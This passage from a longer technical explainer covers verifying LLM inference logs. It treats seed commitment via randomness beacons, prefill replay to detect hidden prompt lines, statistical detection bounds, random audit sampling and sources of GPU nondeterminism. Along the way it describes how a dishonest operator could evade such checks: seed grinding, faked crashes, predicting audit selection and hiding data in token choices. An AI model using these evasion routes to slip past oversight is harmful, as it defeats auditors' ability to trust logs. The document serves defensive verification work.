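A **public randomness beacon** is a service that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, say every minute. The bank logs its input at 10:00:20, and under the rules this entry must use the value from 10:01. The seed is the hash of that value together with the hash of the entry, so every call logged in that minute can use the same beacon value and still get a different seed. Nobody has to be online to answer the bank's request, and the auditor can recompute the seed from public records.

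The bank has to wait up to a minute for each batch. That is fine for a loan, but a chatbot would need a much faster beacon. The time of the log entry also has to be reliable. If the bank could backdate an entry, it could read the 10:01 value first and then search for an input that suits it. Witnesses can prevent this by signing the log's root before the value appears.

The auditor has to take the value from the beacon's own records, not from the bank. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving that a model ran correctly, in which a beacon value determines which parts of the computation the verifier checks. In one test, the researchers substituted a value that selected different parts, and the verifier rejected the proof.

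### The order of events and abandoned calls

Most of these abuses come from doing things in the wrong order:

| Order of events | What the bank can still do |
|---|---|
| Output first, then the seed | Search for a seed that makes the declared prompt give the same output |
| Seed first, then the input | Search for an innocent wording that gives the output it wants |
| Input first, then a seed the bank picks | Try seeds in private and log the one it likes |
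| Input first, then a seed the bank can't predict, then the run | Abandon the call and start again |

In the last case, the bank sees the answer before anyone else. It can fake a crash, log the application again and get another draw. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the number of retries has a limit and that auditors can check it. With a limit of three, the bank gets four draws, or two bits of influence, which raises the chance of a refusal from 30% to 76%.

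A better rule is that a crashed call must run again with the same input and seed. The second attempt should give the answer that the first would have given, so an honest bank loses nothing. The rule also removes any benefit from faking a crash, because a bank that wants a new draw has to make a new entry. Since entries are numbered, the bank would then have to explain the extra call.

The new entry needs a new seed even if the application is the same. The bank has already seen the old seed, so if that seed were reused, the bank could look for a wording that changes the output from "approve" to "refuse".

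### Randomness that depends on the text so far

With H(seed ‖ i), an operator that has the seed can compute every draw before the model generates any tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose preventing this by computing the randomness for the next token as H(K, seed, x), where x is the prompt and all the tokens so far. Changing one token then changes all the later draws, and nobody can compute the draw for position 40 before choosing the first 39 tokens.

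They designed this variant to slow down a thief. In their experiments, about 2% of tokens were "branching points", where honest noise left more than one token possible. A thief can hide data by choosing between the possible tokens at these points. If the thief knew all the draws in advance, they could search for a version of the text with unusually many branching points. Under the variant, each alternative text needs its own series of hashes, and a server that has to produce tokens at a minimum speed has no time to explore many of them. If every branching point offers two tokens, their proof shows that the thief can then hide at most a little over 0.02 bits per token, or about ten bits in a 500-token answer.

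The proof requires a seed longer than the answer. At roughly 16 bits per token, a 500-token answer needs a seed of more than 8,000 bits. A trusted server could expand a shorter seed to this length. In a stricter version, the trusted server also keeps K and releases the randomness one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues expect these steps to add little overhead compared with running the model.

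The variant also makes some hidden inputs easier to detect, because x includes the prompt. For example, the mild secret line lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.65. With the ordinary method, the original run and the re-run use the same draw, so they disagree in only 8% of calls. With the variant, the line also changes the randomness, so the two runs draw independently and disagree in 43% of calls.

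This works against an employee who secretly adds a line to the prompt and leaves the rest of the software alone, but not against an operator that rewrites the software to compute the randomness from the recorded prompt while running the model on the altered one. Keeping K on a trusted server doesn't prevent this, because the server receives only the text that the operator sends it.

### What current software and services offer

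An operator that runs its own model can already control the seed. Karvonen and colleagues report that vLLM accepts a seed as a standard setting, and their method works with unmodified vLLM. When the two sides shared a seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. When the researchers deliberately gave the provider the wrong seed, they could detect this reliably from 100 to 500 tokens for two models with about 8 billion parameters.

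The same seed doesn't automatically produce the same random choices in different programs. To compare vLLM with Hugging Face's software, Karvonen and colleagues had to write code that reproduced vLLM's sampling procedure. A bank and an auditor who use different programs would have to do the same.

Commercial services promise much less. OpenAI introduced a seed setting for two of its models in November 2023, and its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". In 2026, the reference page for the Chat Completions interface still describes the setting as a beta feature. OpenAI makes a best effort to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but does not guarantee it. The response can also include a `system_fingerprint`, a label for the configuration of OpenAI's servers, so that users can notice changes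 that might affect the result. Microsoft uses almost the same wording for the OpenAI models it hosts, and warns that results are generally less repeatable when a request allows a longer answer.

OpenAI now recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. Its request settings, listed in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, include the temperature but no seed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user noticed the omission and claimed that OpenAI had also deprecated the seed in the older interface, though the reference page doesn't mark it as deprecated.

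To test how repeatable a hosted model was, Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever they diverged. At about 95% of the points in the tree, there was only one next token, which still leaves many chances for a long answer to diverge. For Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran on their own machines with vLLM, the figure was 99.8%. They attribute much of the difference to the varying load and hardware of a large service.

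Someone who can't set the seed can ask for a temperature of 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, so the seed has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B by comparing their answers with those from a trusted copy. A bank could use the same setting for its loan decisions, which would end both seed search and repeated drawing. But the bank could find out in advance what any wording of the prompt produces, so before logging anything it could search for an innocent-looking prompt that gives the decision it wants. A temperature of 0 is safe only if the bank can't vary the input.

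None of these commercial settings commits the operator to anything. The user picks the seed and, with a closed model, can use it only to send the same request to the same company again. If the company adds a secret line to every request, both runs will include it and the two answers will match.

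## Re-running a recorded call

Once the log holds an input, an output and a seed that the bank couldn't choose, an auditor can re-run the call to check whether the logged input and seed produce the logged output.

### The replay, step by step

Suppose the bank's model now writes whole decision letters of about 400 tokens, and the auditor wants to check one of them.

1. The bank reveals the input tokens, the sampling settings, its half of the seed and the salts. The auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the log, and combines the two random numbers to get the seed.
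2. The auditor loads the model and hashes the weights and any adapters, to confirm that they are the ones named in the entry.
3. The auditor joins the recorded output to the recorded input and gives the model the whole text at once. This single pass, known as prefill, returns the logits for every position in the text.
4. At each position in the output, the auditor's software turns the logits into probabilities, derives the random numbers from the seed, and picks a token.
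5. The software compares its picks with the recorded tokens and notes every position where they differ.

Rinberg and colleagues give pseudocode for this check. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
text = input + output
logits = prefill(model, text)
mismatches = 0
for i = 1 to length(output):
    p = probabilities for the token that follows input + output[1 .. i−1]
    expected = sample(p, H(seed ‖ i))
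    if expected ≠ output[i]:
        mismatches = mismatches + 1
```

The software works out which token the declared model would have chosen at each point in the recorded letter, given the letter up to that point, without having the model write a new one.

The recorded output has to contain every token the model generated. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and services often hide this text from the user. If the bank logged only the letter, the auditor couldn't reproduce the logits, because the model had its reasoning in the context when it wrote the letter. The recorded output also has to include the marker that ends the answer, because otherwise the bank could cut off an inconvenient last paragraph and every remaining token would still match.

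The auditor has to control the machine that runs the check. If the bank's staff controlled it, they could add the secret line to the re-run too, and the tokens would match. Rinberg and colleagues propose an isolated "verification server" inside the company that runs the model. It doesn't need to be fast, so it can run simple code and stay offline most of the time. An auditor could use the same design and keep the machine in the bank's building, so the weights never leave the building.

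### Why the check uses the recorded text

The auditor could instead have the model write the letter again from the beginning and compare the two letters. This would work with exact arithmetic, but on real hardware, honest runs differ on roughly 2% of tokens, and one difference changes the context for everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside", which lead to different continuations. At a rate of 2%, a 400-token letter would come out identical only about three times in 10,000. The first difference would typically come within about the first 50 tokens, making the rest of the comparison useless.

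Prefill avoids this because the software always gives the model the recorded text. If the software picks "beside" where the letter has "on", it notes one mismatch and tests the next token with "the cat sat on" as the context. An honest letter has about eight scattered mismatches.

Prefill also takes less hardware time per token than generation. A model generating text has to finish token 50 before it can start on token 51. For every new token, the hardware has to reload the stored results for the text so far, and its processors spend much of the time waiting for data. When the text already exists, the hardware can work on all positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as generation, and Rinberg and colleagues say 3 to 10 times. Both groups cite the same analysis by Ege Erdil, so the figures aren't independent.

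The check saves money only on the output, because the original run also prefilled the input. Suppose generating a token costs four times as much as prefilling one. A call with 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens then costs as much as prefilling 2,600 tokens. The check prefills 1,400 tokens, so it costs 54% as much as the original call. That falls to 29% if the output has 4,000 tokens, and rises to about 100% if the output is a one-word verdict.

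Speculative decoding complicates the replay. To speed up generation, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. In a common version, the final text depends on both models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the operator record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement, or the extra token that the large model adds after accepting a whole draft. The verifier would then run prefill on both models. The researchers have not tested this.

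*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes a version of speculative decoding that suits re-execution better. The small draft model and the large model sample with the same random numbers, and the large model's choice never depends on the draft. When the researchers swapped one small model for another, the output stayed the same. An auditor could therefore check such an output with the large model alone.

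### How strongly a hidden input shows

At a given position, let p be the next-token probabilities under the recorded input, and q the probabilities when the model also receives the hidden input. Both include the effects of temperature and any filters. The total variation distance between them is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q. For example, the bank's secret line might change the three possible decisions like this:

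| Token | p (declared prompt) | q (with the secret line) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| refuse | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| refer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so TV is 0.3. The line has moved 0.3 of the probability to "refuse".

The original run and the re-run can both pick "approve" at most 30% of the time, because the model with the secret line picks it only that often. By the same reasoning, they can agree on "refuse" at most 30% of the time and on "refer" at most 10%. So they agree in at most 70% of calls and differ in at least 30%, which is the TV. The TV is a lower limit on how often the runs differ for any pair of distributions and any sampling method, because adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token always gives 1 − TV.

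The upper limit depends on the sampling method. For Gumbel-max sampling with the same noise in both runs and exact arithmetic, Daliri and colleagues prove that the two runs agree with a probability of at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). The chance of a mismatch is therefore between

TV and 2TV/(1 + TV)

Their proof treats Gumbel-max sampling as a race. Each token i gets a random waiting time Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ, and the token with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ wins. This picks the same token as adding Gumbel noise to ln pᵢ. Both runs have the same waiting times, but the original run divides them by q and the re-run divides them by p. Token j wins in both runs if every other token's Eᵢ is larger than Eⱼ × max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ). Because the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the probability of this is

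P(both pick j) = 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

This is at least min(pⱼ, qⱼ) / Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). Over all tokens, the minimums add up to 1 − TV and the maximums to 1 + TV, which gives the bound.

In the example, the exact formula gives a 69.4% chance of agreement, so the decision differs in 30.6% of calls, close to the lower limit of 30% and well below the upper limit of 46%. When there are only two possible tokens, the chance of a mismatch is exactly TV. Daliri and colleagues also tested pairs of real next-token distributions from a large and a small version of Google's Gemma model, and agreement was often close to the best possible. If distributions from two prompts behave like distributions from two models, the lower limit is a fair estimate of the actual mismatch rate.

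The upper limit of 2TV/(1 + TV) doesn't apply to inverse-transform sampling. A small change in the probability of a token early in the list shifts the running total for every token after it, so the two runs can differ much more often than that limit.

The auditor can add up the chances of a mismatch at each position to get the expected number for a whole letter. If the hidden input causes an average TV of 0.05 over 400 tokens, it produces between 20 and 38 mismatches on average. Honest noise of 2% would produce about eight. If honest mismatches occurred independently, only about one honest letter in 5,000 would have 20 or more. The tampered letter also has honest noise, so its total will usually be higher than the hidden input alone would cause.

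In a 40-token answer, the same hidden input would cause only two mismatches on average, and about one in five answers with no hidden input also have at least two.

The average TV of 0.05 is an assumption. Karvonen and colleagues changed the model, settings and seed in their controlled tests, but not the prompt, so their results don't show how far a typical secret instruction moves the probabilities. An instruction to sound more cheerful might change words in every sentence, while one about a single district might change almost none.

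### Hidden inputs that are hard to detect

The bank's secret line mainly affects whether the letter says "approve" or "refuse". The auditor gives the declared model the recorded text, so once that text says "refuse", the model also predicts an ordinary refusal letter. The hidden line may therefore cause just one mismatch, among about eight that would occur without it. Using the recorded text stops ordinary noise from affecting later words, but it also limits the effect of a hidden input in the same way.

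Re-running a tampered call may not produce a single mismatch. In the original loan example, the secret line lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.27. The total variation distance is 0.46, so the decisive word still matches in 54% of tampered calls.

The auditor can address this by checking the decision separately from the rest of the letter. The decisive word would differ in about 46 of 100 tampered letters, compared with about two of 100 honest letters if the honest mismatch rate of 2% also holds for that word. If the auditor averaged over every token in the tampered letters, the 46 extra mismatches would be spread among about 800 honest ones.

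How the auditor groups the calls also matters. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't know in advance whether an attack will be concentrated on one user, one machine or the first token of many answers, so no grouping is right for every case. An auditor who suspects discrimination by address, for example, should compare calls by district.

A single mismatch can also be informative. Benign noise mostly changes the output when two tokens are nearly tied, and margin scores can measure how far the recorded token was from being chosen. The auditor can also let the model continue from the token it chose in the re-run, to see whether it would have written an approval letter.

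Recorded reasoning gives the auditor more evidence. If the model wrote that it had to refuse because the applicant lives near the harbour, the declared model would be very unlikely to choose those tokens. The bank could instruct the model not to mention the district, but the model would still have to produce reasoning that leads to a refusal, which gives the two runs more chances to differ.

For an applicant from another district, the secret line may change the probabilities so little that the seed still produces the same tokens. The re-run then matches exactly even though the record is false, because re-execution can detect unrecorded text only through its effect on the output.

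This usually does the applicant no harm, but sometimes giving the model the information is itself a violation. If the bank promised not to show the model an applicant's medical records but showed them anyway, it broke its promise even if the letter stayed the same. To detect that, the auditor would need other evidence, such as a record of all data entering the machine.

**Rare triggers.** If the secret line affects only one applicant in 10,000, no check of the other 9,999 letters will reveal it.

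Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of calls are tampered with, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is one in 10,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 46,000. The required sample size depends on the share of tampered calls and hardly at all on the total number of calls, so rare triggers are much easier to find at a large service. A company that answers a billion requests can easily check 46,000 of them, but a bank that makes 12,000 loan decisions a month would need almost four months to make that many.

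If one tampered call isn't convincing by itself, the auditor needs an even larger sample. To be 99% confident of collecting 100 tampered calls when they make up 1% of the traffic, the auditor needs to sample 12,460 calls.

### What a mismatch doesn't reveal

The replay produces a list of positions where the tokens differ. The list doesn't identify the cause, which could be a hidden prompt, a wrong model, a software bug or a hardware fault.

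These causes can produce similar match rates. When Karvonen and colleagues compared tokens under a shared seed, honest runs matched on 95% to 100% of tokens, depending on the model and the software. Models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits per number matched on 92% or 93%. A 400-token letter with 20 mismatches from a hidden input and eight from ordinary noise would also match on 93%. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because a model often gives one token nearly all the probability.

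Karvonen and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in November 2025, when they sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and compared the temperature-0 answers with those of a trusted copy. Groq's answers stayed close to the trusted copy's, while those from Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more. The researchers inspected the answers by hand and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. The replay had responded to a different prompt, although nobody accused the companies of hiding theirs. The researchers couldn't have learned this from the score alone, and they did not work out how much of the divergence came from other causes.

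An auditor can narrow down the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the mismatches disappear with an earlier version of the weights, the bank may have forgotten to update the log. If a whistleblower supplies the secret line, the auditor can add it to the input and repeat the check. A drop from 28 mismatches to 8 would be strong evidence that the model had received that line or something very similar. The auditor should test any innocent explanation the bank offers the same way.

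The pattern across calls can also help distinguish a compressed model, which affects letters to applicants from every district, from the secret line, which mostly affects letters to applicants from the harbour. As follow-up, Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the machine, examining code changes and access logs, and checking whether flagged calls share a machine or software version.

### Random audits

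A busy service will usually check only a sample of its calls. Suppose the bank tampered with k calls, the auditor selects each call independently with probability r, and a check on a tampered call succeeds with probability d. A given tampered call then escapes with probability 1 − rd. If the checks succeed or fail independently, all k calls escape with probability (1 − rd)ᵏ, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − rd)ᵏ

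If every check on a tampered call succeeds (d = 1), this gives:

| Tampered calls | Auditor checks 1% | Auditor checks 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Weaker checks reduce these chances. If the auditor can compare only the decisive word, which differs in 46% of tampered calls, and investigates every difference, the chance of detecting at least one of 100 tampered calls falls to 37% when 1% of calls are audited and 90% when 5% are. For calls with 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, auditing 5% adds less than 3% to the cost of running the model.

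Sampling gives little protection against someone who tampers with a single call. An employee with a grudge against one applicant needs only one false refusal, and a 5% risk of being caught may not deter them. Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because they can't tell when the guard is watching. They note that this deterrent fails if everyone can escape at once.

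The auditor can check some calls more often than others, for example by re-running every refusal but only 1% of approvals. A bank that wanted to approve loans for its friends would then face very little risk of detection. Applicants could also have the right to request a re-run of their own letter, which would raise the chance of detection from 5% of d to d for those who used it.

These figures hold only if the bank can't predict which calls the auditor will check. If it can, it will use the secret line only in the other calls, and even a 50% audit will find nothing. The bank could learn the selection from a leak or an obvious pattern, such as every hundredth call, or it might recognise test requests by their form. Karvonen and colleagues warn that if customers check a provider only with requests at temperature 0, the provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one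 for the rest.

Rinberg and colleagues require that an attacker can neither predict the selection nor change the odds. They suggest making the random choice inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can sign a statement identifying the code it is running.

A public randomness beacon would also work. At the end of each day, witnesses sign the root of the log, which by then contains all the inputs and outputs. The auditor waits for the next beacon value, hashes it together with each entry's number, and checks the entries whose hashes fall in the lowest 5% of the possible range. By the time the bank learns which entries were selected, it can no longer change them, and anyone can verify that the auditor didn't skip any.

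By then, the bank may already have sent the letters. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verification server could hold back outgoing text, and that the model could regenerate any answer that fails the check. Loan applicants could wait until the end of the day, though a chatbot's users wouldn't. If the bank had to hold its letters until the auditor finished, any false refusal found in the sample would never reach the applicant.

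## Why identical inputs can give different outputs

An honest bank's 400-token letter has about eight mismatches, which come from the way computers add numbers. A dishonest bank can blame its own mismatches on the same cause.

In double precision, a standard format for decimals, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The format holds a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after every addition, and changing the order can change the rounding. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

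### From a rounding error to a different sentence

Language models often use a coarser format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Most of their work consists of matrix products, in which every entry is a sum of many smaller products. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
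- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The next layer takes this result as its input, and after dozens of layers the logits are slightly different too. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the logits from ordinary batched runs of Llama 3.1 8B with those from a repeatable reference run. Among the 50 leading tokens, the largest difference was typically 0.33 and never more than 0.91.

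Rounding differences usually don't change the text, because one token is far ahead of the others. But if "approve" has a logit of 5.00 and "refuse" has 4.95, lowering "approve" by 0.04 and raising "refuse" by 0.04 makes a model at temperature 0 write "refuse" instead. In general, if no logit moves by more than ε, the top token can change only if its lead was less than 2ε. At higher temperatures, the same rule applies to the scores after the software adds the seeded noise.

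Chu and colleagues tested five models at temperature 0 and found that batching changed the chosen token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For the four ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the alternative token was always among the top three.

One changed token can change the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under a realistic load. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch that matched.

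### Why the order of additions changes

A server would give exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in exactly the same groups. Many engineers attribute differing outputs to the thousands of processor cores in a graphics chip (GPU), which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Horace He argues that this is not the cause, because the operations that a language model normally uses to generate text don't depend on which core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

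The groups change because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For each operation, the server runs a small GPU program called a kernel. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts at the end. It may also switch to another kernel that suits the smaller size, and both changes alter the order of additions.

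The bank's log contains the applicant's input, but not how many other requests the server was handling. Gond and colleagues observe that for most kernels only the shape of the batch matters, not the content of the other requests. In principle, the bank could log the shape at every step, and the auditor could fill the batch with dummy requests. But the auditor would then have to generate the letter token by token in a full batch, which would take far more compute than prefill.

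Large models run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. In one common arrangement, the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, and a token's position in the batch determines the order of additions, which can affect rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the number of GPUs, the GPU version or the batch size can change responses significantly. This affects reasoning models most, because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought and the final answer.

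Changing only the type of chip is enough to change the result. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on two generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the H100, and none of them matched. The comparison used hashes that included the logits, which differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text itself may often have been the same.

Prefix caching is another source of differences. All the bank's loan requests begin with the same prompt, so the server can store the intermediate results for that prompt and reuse them. Some software then processes the stored tokens and the new ones in separate blocks. In an example from Horace He, each block holds up to 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are stored while 48 are new. The software needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs only four, so the additions are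 grouped differently. Splitting a long prompt into chunks can have a similar effect.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an expert may have limited capacity, so the other requests in the batch can affect which experts process the applicant's tokens. A token sent to a different expert passes through different weights, which can change the result much more than rounding does.

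With speculative decoding, the large model checks several drafted tokens in one step instead of generating one token, which again changes the shape of the computation. A slight change in the logits can also change which drafted tokens the model accepts.

### One prompt, 1,000 runs and 80 answers

He tested how much this matters with Qwen3-235B, an open model. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

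All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged in the middle of a sentence about where Feynman was born, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight continuing "New York City".

He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size. This time all 1,000 answers were identical. Only three kinds of operation needed new kernels, because the rest don't add up long lists of numbers:

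1. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token, one core always handles a token's whole sum, even if other cores are idle.
2. For matrix products, the software uses one kernel configuration for all batch sizes.
3. For attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, the software splits the text into pieces of a fixed size. It might divide 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where ordinary software might choose four pieces of 250 because four cores happen to be free.

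The fixed order prevents the software from using the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, while the first repeatable version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced the repeatable version's time to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

### Deterministic modes and the auditor's prefill

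vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference program, now offer modes based on this idea. SGLang's mode also replaces the function that picks each token, because the standard one can give different results in different batches even with the same seed. The new function uses a hash to derive Gumbel noise from the seed.

These modes may not make the auditor's check exact, because generation and prefill can use different kernels. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested this on an H200 GPU by generating answers and then computing the logits for the same text with prefill. The table shows how many of 384 pairs of logits were identical to the last bit. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

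| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode with FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode with Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode with FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode with Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

An auditor who relied on a mode labelled "deterministic" could therefore reproduce one model's logits exactly and almost none of another's. Qin and colleagues don't consider the mismatches necessarily bugs, since the modes may still do what their developers intended. Most of these differences probably wouldn't change a token, but an auditor who compares hashes of logits needs every bit to match.

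Vosti, the researchers' own inference program, is based on a precise definition of determinism. With the model and deployment configuration fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, including the seed, must always get bitwise-identical logits and the same token at every output position that both reach. Other customers' requests, the way the server splits the prompt, and the contents of its cache must make no difference.

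Vosti chooses its kernels when it starts and never changes them in response to load. It reuses stored results only if the tokens before them are identical. The researchers used automated proof tools to check that scheduling and caching don't change a request's logits, and that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given token. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip behave as expected. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

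The proof doesn't show that the answers are correct. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would also satisfy their definition.

### Correcting the differences afterwards

LLM-42 leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects their output:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It then passes these tokens through the same model again, in a pass of fixed size. Since the shape is always the same, so is the order of additions.
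3. If the second pass agrees, the server releases the tokens. If it disagrees at, say, the twentieth token, the server keeps the first 19, takes the twentieth from the second pass and generates the rest again.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, so that earlier noise can't affect later tokens.

The second pass is much like the auditor's replay, except that the server runs it before anyone sees the answer. An auditor who repeats the fixed-size passes on the same kind of chip should get an exact match.

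Checking more tokens at once makes better use of the chip, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server regenerated about 7% of tokens with 32 tokens per check, and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches of tokens from several requests together.

LLM-42 can make answers repeatable for selected requests in a batch. In a test on an H100 with 11 simultaneous requests, ordinary SGLang generated 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 generated 911. A bank could use LLM-42 to make answers repeatable for its loan decisions but not for its customer-service chatbot. The regulator would have to decide which kinds of request need repeatable answers, because a bank that could turn the setting off for individual applicants could still blame a mismatch on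 noise.

MarginGate reduces the work further by using the second pass to check a step only when the two highest logits are close. For Llama 3.1 8B, it checked 18.56% of steps, and all the test outputs matched the reference. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose two highest logits were close much more often, it checked 49.5% of steps and took longer than LLM-42, which checks every step.

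MarginGate's weakness is that someone has to choose how small a lead counts as close. Given the largest difference measured, a lead of about 1.81 should have made Llama's choice safe, but a threshold of 2 still left 1.7% of outputs different from the reference. Only a threshold of 4 made them all match. A threshold that worked on the test prompts may miss a close choice on a loan application, and then a letter written without hidden inputs would fail an exact check. The researchers also tested MarginGate only at temperature 0.

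### Fixing the machine or the arithmetic

EigenAI, a commercial service, keeps as much as possible the same between runs. Every request specifies a GPU type, a driver version and the hash of a container (a package that holds the inference program and the software it needs), all of which the operator and the verifier must both use. The program is based on the open-source llama.cpp, uses a fixed seed and has custom kernels that always add numbers in the same order.

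According to Alves and colleagues, 10,000 runs on two H100 machines all produced matching hashes. Varying the batch size by 20% in either direction made no difference. They also found that faulty memory could change the results, and fixed this by turning on error correction. These are the company's own tests, and the paper doesn't name the model.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library that performs floating-point operations in the same order on different GPUs. If GPUs give different results mostly because their software adds numbers in a different order, RepOps can make the results match without requiring everyone to buy the same kind of GPU. The library covers the operations needed for DistilBERT (a small language model) and the Llama family. It runs on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so it doesn't yet work on other manufacturers' chips.

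Exact arithmetic also makes it possible to settle a dispute without re-running the whole model. Suppose the auditor has only a small computer and asks two companies to re-run a letter, and they return different results:

1. Each company sends hashes of its intermediate results after each step. The auditor finds the first step at which the hashes differ.
2. For that step, each company sends a hash for every operation, covering the numbers that went in and came out. The auditor finds the first operation on which they disagree.
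3. The companies reveal the data for that operation. The auditor recomputes it and sees who is wrong.

Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If both lie, the auditor catches one of them but may accept the other's false answer.

The bank could also be one of the two parties. If it had used the secret line about the harbour district, it would have to defend a chain of operations from the logged input to the letter it sent. At least one of those operations would be false, and the auditor would find it by following the procedure.

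### What repeatability costs

The measured costs vary widely, and most come from the developers of the system in question:

| System | Model and hardware | Cost compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, checking every request | Llama 3.1 8B, A6000 | 65% more time |
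| MarginGate | Llama 3.1 8B, A6000 | 29% more time |
| Vosti | Llama and Gemma models, H200 | Slower, but generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| EigenAI | Unnamed model, H100 | 1.8% more time |
| RepOps | 1-billion-parameter Llama model, A100 | About 60% more |

Chu and colleagues measured the figure for LLM-42 when comparing that system with their own. In tests by Gond and colleagues on an H100, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, even when every request needed a repeatable answer. The slowdown also depends on how busy the server is. MarginGate's extra time for Llama rose from 29% with eight requests in a batch to 74% with 64.

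EigenAI's 1.8% slowdown is far smaller than the others, but it was measured at only one batch size. The company compared its kernels with NVIDIA's standard library, not with the fastest mode of vLLM or SGLang. Even for the same kernels, the slowdown can vary widely between tests. Horace He estimated that batch-invariant matrix products were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63% slowdown at the sizes used in one part of Llama. A bank would have to measure the slowdown with its own model, chips and traffic.

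### Different chips, closed libraries and old software

Of these systems, only RepOps aims for identical results on different types of chip. The others assume that the bank and the auditor use the same type. Vosti also supports only one GPU at a time and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which leaves out many of the largest models in use.

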